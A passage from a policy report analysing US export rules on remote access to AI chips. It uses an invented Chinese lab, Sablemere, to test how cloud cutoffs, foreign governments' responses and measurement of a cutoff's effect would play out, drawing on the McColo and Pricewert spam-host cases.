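The main duty appears in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre supplying significant compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5. Group D:5 is BIS's list of arms-embargoed countries, which had 22 members in January 2025, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

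If Sablemere is headquartered in Shanghai, the rule also covers compute for its subsidiary in Singapore. The rule would not restrict Sablemere's compute if the company were Swiss and had a Swiss parent, however dangerous its model.

BIS will also review licence applications case by case, so a licence requirement is not quite a ban. To cut Sablemere off, BIS would have to refuse the licences or grant them on condition that the data centre stopped serving it.

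The duty applies to "significant compute", which means more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power) in one data centre or across linked data centres. Linked data centres operate as a single system, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. An operator that supplies Chinese companies with 8 million TPP at each of two linked sites would exceed the threshold, even though neither site does alone.

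BIS may need to clarify whether operators should total compute for each customer separately or for all covered customers together. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to compute for covered "companies", which suggests a combined total. The rule's introduction refers in one place to compute for "an entity", which could mean a separate total for each customer. If operators have to combine customers' compute, a small Chinese firm could lose its access because the same data centre also serves Sablemere.

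Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 5,000 chips to serve local banks and a year later wants to rent 2,000 of them to Sablemere. BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Malaysia, although the chips would not move or change owner. The operator would need a licence even if it had bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter.

The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a shop or social network shows its users. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But Alibaba and ByteDance run these systems and also develop large AI models, so an operator would have to find out what these customers were doing with the chips as well as who they were.

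**Existing customers.** A data centre that was already supplying significant compute to a covered company has 90 days to get a licence to continue. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and reports that chips already in transit when the rule took effect may arrive until 21 December 2026. If Sablemere had started a 90-day training run on 19 November, it could have finished before the deadline. Such a delay would be a serious weakness in an emergency cutoff, but BIS wrote the rule as a general trade control.

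BIS also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. The exemption appears to remove only the country requirement, so an American provider in Malaysia would still need a licence to supply Sablemere above the threshold.

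The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, and with it an export classification for AI model weights. Officials who wanted to stop Sablemere from moving its weights out of Malaysia would therefore need another legal basis.

### How much compute the threshold allows

A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to:

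12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

It takes only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips to reach the same total.

If Sablemere trained a model on 760 H100s and achieved 40% of their peak speed, it would get:

760 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations a second

A training run of 10^25 operations would take about 386 days, and one of 10^26 would take more than ten years. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve these times, because the H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations a second. By comparison, renting 20,000 H100s would put Sablemere at about 26 times the threshold.

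Sablemere could stay below the threshold and still train something close to a leading open-weight model of two years ago, though not a frontier model of 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s. H800s have the same TPP as H100s, so 760 of them could have supplied those hours in about five months.

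The threshold is poorly suited to stopping a finished model from running. In early 2025 DeepSeek said its public service used an average of about 1,800 H800s, so a data centre could have supplied about two-fifths of those chips without reaching the threshold. Counting linked data centres together also restricts a chatbot less than a training run, because copies of a chatbot can run in unconnected data centres.

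### Data centres on American soil

The November rule does not reach an American provider that rents Sablemere chips in Virginia. Although one passage covers data centres "wherever located", the rule requires a licence only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Delivering chips to Virginia is none of these, because an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country. The passage on later changes of use also mentions only overseas data centres.

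BIS's older view that cloud computing is a service, not an export, supports the same conclusion. A law firm alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the new rule narrows this view but does not entirely overturn it.

It seems odd that Sablemere could rent 20,000 chips in Virginia without an export licence, while its supplier in Malaysia would need one to provide 800 H100s. One defence is that the government can more easily cut off a customer renting chips in Virginia, where the machines, staff and records are under American jurisdiction, though officials would still need a legal power to do it.

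The government's main power to cut off a foreign customer today is a sanctions listing, which applies to any amount of compute. If Sablemere were working for Chinese military intelligence, BIS could also use its controls on American support for such agencies. Neither power depends on exporting a chip, but training a risky model might not be sufficient grounds for using either against a commercial laboratory.

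The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a more direct way to close the gap. A 2024 version passed the House but stalled in the Senate, and industry groups and foreign governments have objected to the current bill (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly and recommends widening the definition.

The table assumes that Sablemere is Chinese, that it is the only covered customer at each site, and that the provider began serving it after the rule took effect.

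| What Sablemere rents | Does the provider need a licence under the November rule? | Would a sanctions listing require a cutoff? |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s from an American company in Virginia | No | Yes |
| 2,000 H100s from an American company's branch in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 H100s from a Malaysian company | Yes | Not directly |
| 500 H100s from a Malaysian company at one unlinked site | No | Not directly |
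| 500 H100s at each of two linked sites in Malaysia, from a Malaysian company | Yes | Not directly |
| 2,000 H100s from a Malaysian company, only for an online shop's recommender system | No | Not directly |

An American cutoff of Sablemere would therefore need both powers. OFAC would list the laboratory, which would require American companies to close its accounts, and BIS would refuse licences to foreign operators that supplied it above the threshold. Sablemere's foreign accounts below the threshold would remain open unless OFAC could persuade or threaten the providers into closing them.

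### Threats to future supply

A data centre that continues to serve Sablemere may not be making any new transfer for BIS to license. That could explain why the rule includes a warning that operators with existing Chinese customers may "face future export restrictions" if they don't get a licence in time.

An operator that plans to expand has good reason to comply, because losing access to Nvidia's next chips could cost far more than losing one customer. The threat is weaker if the operator already has all the chips it needs, or if Sablemere will pay enough to make up for the loss. BIS faced a similar problem in April 2022, when it cut off Aeroflot and other Russian airlines from American parts and services, but the airlines kept flying the planes they already had.

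Chip sellers can make the threat more immediate than BIS can. Even before the rule, Nvidia had reportedly set a threshold of 51% non-China revenue for its cloud customers (Udinmwen (2026), *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). After the rule, sellers reportedly refused to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese firms (Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). This condition is much stricter than BIS's threshold and would shut out a small Chinese company along with Sablemere.

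BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse status under US export controls. It could put the companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. These threats give the Malaysian government a reason to inspect its own data centres, which American officials cannot do without its cooperation. But a restriction on the whole country would also hurt operators that had never served Sablemere, and US officials might hesitate to impose it on a friendly government over one data centre.

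### Whether earlier deployments were legal

Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable" claims about data centres that were already serving Chinese companies. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and states that suppliers already needed a licence to export advanced chips "for" companies from the embargoed countries. The claims seem to depend largely on what "for" means here.

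A broad reading of "for" would include chips that a Malaysian company had bought to rent to Sablemere. That company's supplier might then have broken the law before November 2026. On a narrower reading, the supplier needed a licence only if Sablemere or one of its subsidiaries was going to receive the chips. The Wiley law firm's alert supports the narrower reading, stating that export controls did not previously bar data centres from providing this kind of remote access.

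BIS's older opinions on cloud computing make the narrower reading seem more convincing. BIS would also have had less need for a new control if the old rules already covered these rentals. The government could reply that those opinions dealt with the computing service, while the licence requirement applied to the earlier shipment of the chips.

Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). BIS confirmed this in guidance on 31 May 2026. By then there were questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026).

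Under the same guidance, "bona fide operators" of data centres did not have to stop using their existing chips until further notice. BIS did not define the phrase (Holland & Knight, 2026). An operator that is unsure about its past shipments could therefore apply for a licence to continue legally, but doing so would tell BIS about service that the bureau might consider unlawful. Some operators may prefer to drop their Chinese customers quietly, which would end the service but leave officials knowing less about where those customers had been.

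### Whether BIS can enforce it

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about BIS's capacity, its choice of countries and the cost of compliance. Capacity looks like the hardest problem, because as recently as 2025 BIS reportedly had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, which includes four of the five newly restricted countries.

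Remote access is also harder to detect than smuggling. An inspector who visits a Malaysian data centre can count the chips and confirm that none has gone to China, but cannot tell from the count whether somebody in Shanghai is using them. To find that out, the inspector would need customer and billing records, and might have to trace a local company back to its Chinese parent.

American providers are easier to investigate because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities with a warrant or other legal order demand data the providers control, even if it is stored abroad. A Malaysian provider with no American business may be beyond the reach of such an order. BIS could ask for its records as a condition of a chip licence, but that gives the bureau little leverage over a provider that never applies for one.

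The new country requirement should help with future shipments, since BIS can ask who will use the chips before they leave. Customers may look for compute in a sixth country, but the Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Adding a country would restrict new deliveries there, but its data centres would keep the chips they already had, and BIS would still have to find out who was using them.

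## How foreign providers and governments respond

US officials can threaten a foreign data centre's chip supply, but they cannot make its owner or its government cooperate. The owner can comply with the cutoff, or keep the customer and perhaps take on others that rivals have refused. Its government can help the United States, make compliance illegal, or pay for data centres that depend less on American supply.

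### Governments that helped

On 16 November 2026, the day the United States announced its rule on remote access to AI chips, Singapore's government said it did "not condone" companies that use Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The next day Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks on how companies there use their chips, but added that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). American officials could therefore expect help with an inspection, but not necessarily a Singaporean order to drop a customer that had broken no local law.

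Singapore has less to lose from cooperating than one would expect from the sales figures. Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips were in use there in 2025, because most went straight to other countries. On 1 December a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, praised Singapore's cooperation on export rules, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026).

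On 24 November the United States added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and six related firms to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, citing a risk that they would divert advanced chips. Malaysia's trade ministry then had its investment agency tell data centres not to host the seven firms, lease them space or provide them services, as Mustaffa reported in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026).

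Malaysia went further than the American listing, which did not forbid services, by asking its data centres to cut links with the listed firms. This was close to a national cutoff of named customers, although CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) describes it as advice rather than an order. At least one large operator followed the advice. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne had dropped Speedmatrix, one of the seven firms, by 3 December.

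Malaysia had a lot of investment to protect. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved RM123.5 billion of data centre and cloud investment, 35% of all approved investment. The United States was its largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion, compared with RM38 billion from China.

The Gulf's best-known case of compliance came earlier, in late 2023, when G42, a leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both American and Chinese partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company the following April. The November rule's limit on serving Chinese companies also applies in the Gulf, though the rule does not single out the region.

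### Chip sellers and banks

The rule gave data centres with existing Chinese customers until February 2027 to get a licence, but their suppliers did not wait for the deadline. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. These reports come from *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

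Large American cloud companies can pay for data centres with their own cash and the bond market. In Southeast Asia, outside owners lease out 84% of capacity and rely mainly on bank loans, according to Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. If a tenant may have to leave because BIS refuses a licence, the lender can no longer count on the rent meant to repay the loan.

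Syndicated loans, which several banks fund together, have raised $48 billion for the region's data centres since 2023. Local banks provided 31% of that, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Chinese lenders may have more at stake through their loans to technology companies. Fifteen of them pledged $18.9 billion to a loan for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reportedly to finance data centres in the region.

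The amount of business the rule has stopped is uncertain. AIAIAI.FYI, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business by early December, but notes that the figure has no second source. That would be about 7% of the $168 billion the world spends on cloud infrastructure each quarter, or a smaller share if the contracts run for years. Some of the delayed business could return if BIS grants licences. Nanos and colleagues give a figure of at least $11 billion for 2026, but it comes from public trade statistics and seems to measure server shipments rather than lost cloud contracts, so the two figures should not be added together.

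A Shanghai-based former project manager told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He is one anonymous source, and he was talking about unbuilt data centres. The evidence so far shows that the rule quickly slowed new deliveries and lending, but not that Chinese laboratories have lost many chips they were already renting.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training home and run finished models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The rule's threshold favours that split.

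### Taking the refused customer

Southeast Asia's data centres grew partly by serving customers that American rules had shut out. Chinese companies have been unable to import the best AI chips since 2022, and many rented them in the region instead. Garcia Herrero estimates that Chinese owners or tenants account for 32% of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Her upper bound of 63% assumes that every tenant she could not identify is Chinese.

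An operator that already has its chips could keep serving Sablemere, the invented AI laboratory, and charge it high rent. But the operator might lose access to bank loans and new chips, and in the early reports, more operators are trying to leave this business than enter it.

Simpler services are much easier to replace. When Microsoft suspended services to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy in July 2025, Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. The European Union had just sanctioned Nayara because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara, and it was paying for Microsoft's services.

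Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and Teams accounts on 22 July. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the court had decided the case. The dispute shows that a provider may apply a foreign government's sanctions even where they do not clearly bind it, and that a customer with a sympathetic court at home can sometimes get a cutoff reversed within days. An AI laboratory in the same position would have lost about eight days of training, and would have found it harder to replace its cluster than Nayara did to replace its email.

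### Forbidding compliance by law

A government can make it illegal for its companies to obey a foreign order. The best-known law of this kind, the EU's 1996 blocking statute, forbids European companies from complying with the American laws listed in its annex, which mostly concern Cuba and Iran. It also stops European courts from enforcing judgments based on those laws and lets companies sue to recover losses the laws cause. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if disobeying would seriously damage its interests.

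The leading case involved a communications provider, Telekom Deutschland. In November 2018, after President Trump restored sanctions on Iran, it ended its phone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank. Telekom's parent group made about half its revenue in the United States. The bank sued, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice.

The court held in 2021 that the statute applied even though no American official had ordered Telekom to act. A company can normally end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it did so to comply with the listed American sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason. The court also said that a judge should not restore the contract if this would cost the company disproportionately, and should consider whether the company had asked the Commission for permission.

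A cloud provider could therefore face legal trouble if it dropped a customer just after an American listing and could not explain why. But the statute does not cover the November chip rule, because its annex does not list American export controls on AI chips.

Even where the statute applies, it has rarely outweighed American penalties. Germany's maximum fine for breaking the statute is €500,000, whereas the French bank BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay the United States almost $9 billion for violating sanctions. Many large European companies left Iran in 2018 although the EU had just updated the statute to protect their business there.

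A local government can have more influence over a consumer business. In 1997 Walmart's Canadian subsidiary removed Cuban-made pyjamas from its shops to comply with the American embargo. Canada had a law against such compliance and began an investigation. Walmart Canada put the pyjamas back within weeks, even though this exposed its American parent to a penalty in the United States.

China has the broadest set of these laws. Its Ministry of Commerce issued blocking rules in January 2021 that let it forbid compliance with a particular foreign measure. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed that June, forbids anyone to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or organisations. According to the law firm Reed Smith, regulations issued in 2026 added fines, restrictions on trade in services, and restrictions on sending or receiving data across China's border. The data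 restrictions could be especially serious for a cloud provider.

The ministry first used the blocking rules on 2 May 2026, when it forbade compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries that had allegedly traded in Iranian oil. Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* translates the order, which covers asset freezes and transaction bans. The order binds Chinese people and companies, including Chinese subsidiaries of foreign firms, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026).

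Firms that disobey may face warnings, orders to correct their conduct and fines of an unspecified amount, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026*. A harmed Chinese company can also sue them. Firms can apply for an exemption if they can show exceptional hardship (Fortune, 2026).

Suppose that Sablemere is in Shanghai, that OFAC blocks it, and that China's commerce ministry forbids compliance with the listing. Each provider would face a different problem:

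| Provider | Under American law | Under Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| American company with servers in Virginia | Must close the account | The order does not bind the parent, but its business in China could suffer |
| The American company's subsidiary in Shanghai | Usually not bound itself, but its American parent and staff must not help it serve Sablemere | Must not comply with the listing |
| Malaysian company | Not bound directly, but may lose chips or be listed itself | Not bound, although its Chinese employees may be |
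| Chinese cloud company | Not bound directly, but may be listed itself | Must not comply with the listing |

The American company cannot satisfy both governments. Caixin Global (2026) suggests that companies in this position can separate their Chinese business from the rest, apply for an exemption or go to court. They would have to separate the business before the crisis, and an exemption that takes weeks is little use to a provider that OFAC expects to act at once. American law would probably prevail in Virginia, where the machines are, and Chinese law in Shanghai.

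It is still hard to tell how strictly China will enforce its order. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs pointed out that the text gave no instructions for carrying it out. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, international banks and insurers often drop companies under US sanctions anyway because they fear losing access to the American financial system. President Trump said after visiting Beijing in May that he was considering lifting the sanctions on the refineries. If he lifts them as part of a deal, the order may turn out to have been more useful to China as a bargaining tool than as a command to companies.

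China has also used its laws in disputes over AI chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the warning could be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

China responded more cautiously to the November 2026 rule. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement forbade companies to comply.

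### What Chinese clouds can offer

A Chinese cloud provider has the least reason to obey an American cutoff. Whether it can replace the lost compute depends on its chips. Garcia Herrero puts two leading Chinese designs, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, at 55% to 75% below Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Each would therefore do between 25% and 45% of an H100's work. If Sablemere lost 20,000 H100s, it would need:

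20,000 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 44,000 chips at best, or 20,000 ÷ 0.25 = 80,000 at worst

The real number could be higher because it is difficult to keep so many chips working together. Huawei has made progress on this problem with its CloudMatrix 384 system, from 2025, which connects 384 weaker chips. The system can outperform an Nvidia rack of 72 much better chips but uses about four times as much electricity, which a customer willing to pay for the power might accept.

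Supply is the harder limit, because AI companies have to compete for capacity at SMIC, China's main advanced chip manufacturer, which also makes chips for phones and cars. Sablemere would also need to adapt its software, which can take months. DeepSeek reportedly struggled to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025 and went back to Nvidia for training, though it still used Huawei chips to run models.

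Chinese clouds also have some American chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. An American order could not easily stop anyone from using them. But other Chinese companies already want them, so few may be available to a new customer.

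Chinese companies rent a significant part of their compute abroad and could lose access to it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that this rented compute would make up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. Garcia Herrero says Southeast Asia accounts for about two-thirds of this overseas demand. If the region's share of the compute is similar, it supplies roughly 15% of China's total.

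A laboratory outside China that used a Chinese provider would have to trust the company, and the Chinese government, with its weights and data. It could use the provider's data centre in another country, but American rules restrict the supply of new Nvidia chips to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries too.

Foreign governments may also hesitate to fill the gap with Chinese chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei processors. The government withdrew the statement a day later, after American officials noticed it.

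### Building clouds that Washington cannot switch off

U.S. sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, gave Europeans a reason to worry about American clouds. President Trump imposed the sanctions in February 2025 because of the court's case against Israeli leaders. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself, but did not give a full public account of what had happened to Khan's email.

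In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government. Although the court's office network was small, with about 1,800 workstations, it took eight months after the first sanctions just to announce the switch.

American providers have tried to keep such customers by offering more protection. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its European cloud services. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany, run by EU residents. These arrangements would make a cutoff slower and more public, but Amazon still owns the German business. Microsoft's chief lawyer in France told the French Senate in 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities.

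Owning the cloud removes only some of the dependence:

| Where the customer rents | Can the US government order the provider to stop? | Can it restrict new chips? |
|---|---|---|
| An American company's European cloud | Yes, through the parent, although the local subsidiary may resist | Yes |
| A European company that uses Nvidia chips | Not directly | Yes |
| A Chinese company that uses Huawei chips | Not directly | Partly, by restricting chipmaking equipment and parts |

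In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. For now those chips would probably come from Nvidia or another American designer. The United States could stop the operators from buying replacements, though it could not simply switch off the chips they already had. Canada set aside C$2 billion for domestic AI compute in December 2024, and its data centres would have the same weakness.

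Both plans are small by the standards of the largest AI companies. By October 2026, Anthropic alone had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases, about twenty times the size of the European fund.

Domestic data centres would also not have helped Europeans or Canadians in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled Fable for 18 days in response to the American export order. Users there still had access to chips but had lost the model, so they would have needed a comparable model of their own.

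### Do cutoffs speed up rival clouds?

Critics of ordered cutoffs argue that foreign customers learn from each one not to rely on the country that ordered it. Huawei is their best example. Its phone business shrank badly after American controls cut off its supply of TSMC's chips in 2020. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made in China. Huawei now designs the chips that Chinese AI companies would use if they lost Nvidia's.

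But that phone chip took three years to produce, and the AI chips are still well behind the H100 four years after the main controls began. Sablemere could not wait that long, so a rival industry that develops later does little to weaken this year's cutoff, though it could weaken one in 2030.

China's dependence on rented chips suggests that customers do not turn to domestic suppliers first. Many Chinese companies responded to the import ban by looking for the same American chips abroad, and before the November rule the Institute for Progress expected the share doing so to grow. If the rule closes off most overseas rentals, it could help Huawei more than the earlier controls did, because Chinese companies will have fewer alternatives to Huawei's chips.

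Some plans that look like responses to cutoffs came before them. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and in 2025 its officials pressed companies not to buy some Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to sell. The European and Canadian investment plans came before anyone reported the loss of Khan's email or Microsoft suspended Nayara. These disputes probably made the planned spending easier to defend.

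Synergy Research Group estimated that European providers had about 15% of the European cloud market in mid-2025, the same as in 2022 and down from 29% in 2017. The estimate is too early to capture much of the reaction to the cutoffs of 2025 and 2026, but it shows that customers can keep choosing American clouds for years while their governments talk about independence.

The effect should depend on who the government cuts off and why. If OFAC published good evidence that Sablemere had lost control of a dangerous model, a German carmaker would have little reason to leave its American cloud provider. The carmaker might have more reason to leave after a prosecutor lost his email account because of an investigation the President disliked. A rule that cuts off everyone from one country gives every customer from that country a reason to look for other providers, including companies that have never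 rented an AI chip.

China can retaliate much faster than it can build competitive chips. Its trade truce with the United States expires on 10 January 2027. Garcia Herrero considers China's control of rare earths, which many industries need for magnets and electronics, its main source of leverage. Restricting those exports could hurt American manufacturers within weeks, whether or not a Chinese cloud could host Sablemere.

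## Judging whether the cutoff worked

Even if every provider reports within a day of the order that it has closed the customer's accounts, the customer may still have compute through accounts that nobody found, chips of its own, or a new supplier abroad. Officials therefore have to track the customer's compute for months. They should also record its normal usage before issuing the order, because that is hard to reconstruct later.

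### What to measure

| Measure | How to take it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time until service stops | Hours from the order until the last provider closes its accounts | An average hides the one slow provider from which the customer copies its files |
| Share of compute lost | Chips lost, divided by all the chips the customer used before, adjusted for their speed | A count of accounts gives a storage account the same weight as a training cluster |
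| Time until replacement | Days until the customer regains a stated share, such as half | Chips spread over many sites are worth less for training than the same number in one cluster |
| Where the work goes | Country, owner and chip type of each new supplier | A customer that disappears from domestic records may have moved or may have stopped |
| Harm to bystanders | Accounts closed by mistake, hours until they reopened, and service lost by the customer's own users | People who lose service may not know whom to tell |

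The share lost and the time until replacement can be combined into one figure. Suppose Sablemere, the invented foreign laboratory, uses 25,000 chips and an order takes away 24,000. After 60 days it rents the equivalent of 6,000 chips abroad, and after 150 days another 6,000. Over 180 days it would normally have had 4.5 million chip-days. It actually gets:

60 × 1,000 + 90 × 7,000 + 30 × 13,000 = 1.08 million chip-days

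Sablemere has lost 76% of its compute over the six months. An official would report a loss of 96% by looking only at the first day, or 48% by looking only at the last.

This calculation assumes that Sablemere would otherwise have kept using 25,000 chips. If it was about to double its cluster, the order deprived it of more computing power than calculated. Vu and colleagues checked their Kiwi Farms results against a rival forum, and officials could similarly compare Sablemere with laboratories that kept their cloud providers.

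### Two spam hosts in San Jose

The closest thing to a matched comparison between voluntary denial and an order comes from two spam cases. McColo and Pricewert (which also traded as 3FN) were hosting companies that operated in San Jose, California, and were controlled from abroad. Both hosted control servers for botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send spam on command. McColo's network suppliers dropped it voluntarily in November 2008. A judge ordered Pricewert's suppliers to disconnect it in June 2009.

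*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that McColo's two suppliers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, disconnected it on 11 November after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, had been warning about McColo for several years. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* recounts that four days after the disconnection, a reseller that had apparently not heard the news got McColo back online. The botnets started sending spam again, but the network supplying the reseller cut McColo off within hours.

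Pricewert's case moved faster. According to Menn (2009), in *US shuts 'criminal' internet service provider*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued only weeks after it received information about the company. A judge issued a temporary order on 2 June, and spam fell within about two days.

| | McColo | Pricewert |
|---|---|---|
| Who cut it off | Two network suppliers, by choice | Data centres and network suppliers, under a court order |
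| Fall in total spam, measured by Google | 70% | 30% |
| Fall in total spam, measured by the security firm Marshal8e6 | 50% | 15% |
| Time until total spam recovered | Four months | Between a week and more than a month |
| Botnets affected | Five or six of the largest | Mainly one, called Cutwail |

Google's figures for the two falls in spam come from a post quoted by CircleID (2009), and Marshal8e6's from SC Media's *Pricewert shutdown brought only short-lived drop in spam*. Martin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) reported that spam began to rise again within two weeks of the McColo shutdown but took four months to return to its old level.

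Spam's recovery after the Pricewert shutdown is harder to date. Marshal8e6 found spam back to normal in about a week. About four weeks after the shutdown, a Google manager said it was only halfway back, according to SC Media's *Spam increased in Q2 despite 3FN takedown*. Yet Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) later reported that spam had fully recovered in less than a month.

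A rough estimate from Google's figures, assuming spam recovered at a steady rate, is that the McColo shutdown prevented about 42 days' worth of normal spam (half of 70%, over 120 days). The Pricewert shutdown prevented 4.5 days' worth if the recovery took one month and 9 days' worth if it took two. The voluntary McColo shutdown therefore prevented roughly five to nine times as much spam as the court-ordered Pricewert shutdown.

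Estimates also depended heavily on where people measured. Reports of the fall in spam after the McColo shutdown ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the low figures came from firms that counted spam only after their filters had blocked most botnet messages. Clayton studied a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. One of its filters rejected up to 900,000 messages a day to nonexistent addresses before the shutdown, and only about 50,000 afterward.

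The 15% fall in spam after Pricewert may not have been real. A Marshal8e6 analyst said spam could swing that much in a day, and Symantec, another security firm, saw no fall at all. A cloud customer's usage also varies from day to day, so a small drop after an order would be weak evidence that the cutoff worked.

### Why the court order seems to have done worse

The main reason is what each company hosted. Spamhaus' *Impact on Cutwail of 3FN shutdown* (2009) shows that after the Pricewert order, spam from the newer version of the Cutwail botnet stopped completely for two periods of more than eight hours each. By 9 June it was back to about a quarter of its former volume, apparently because the botnet's owners had set up control servers elsewhere. Cutwail was one botnet among many, so its collapse barely changed the total volume of spam.

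The total also includes spam from competitors. Google expected new spammers to fill the gap that Pricewert left. Chips that Sablemere loses will likewise soon go to another customer. That does not matter if officials fear Sablemere's model in particular. If they want less frontier training overall, the cutoff may have shifted training to another company without reducing it.

Spammers had also had seven months to learn from the McColo shutdown. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) suggested that they were building sturdier botnets. In August 2009 Real Host, a Latvian company, went offline and spam fell by 38%, according to Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009). It recovered in two days by Google's count, compared with four months after the McColo shutdown nine months earlier. The 2009 order against Pricewert may therefore have failed sooner than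 the 2008 voluntary denial of McColo because spammers had adapted, rather than because it was an order.

The order against Pricewert did better than the McColo disconnection on other measures. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction* (2009) required data centres to disconnect Pricewert's machines without warning it, keep everyone out of them and preserve records, and it let FTC agents visit to check. Spamhaus, by contrast, assumed that McColo's sudden disconnection had set back any police investigation of its customers. The injunction also bound any supplier that knew about it and kept serving Pricewert, whereas the reseller that reconnected McColo had broken no order. The court later had Pricewert's servers seized for sale and ordered the company to surrender $1.08 million, according to the FTC (2010).

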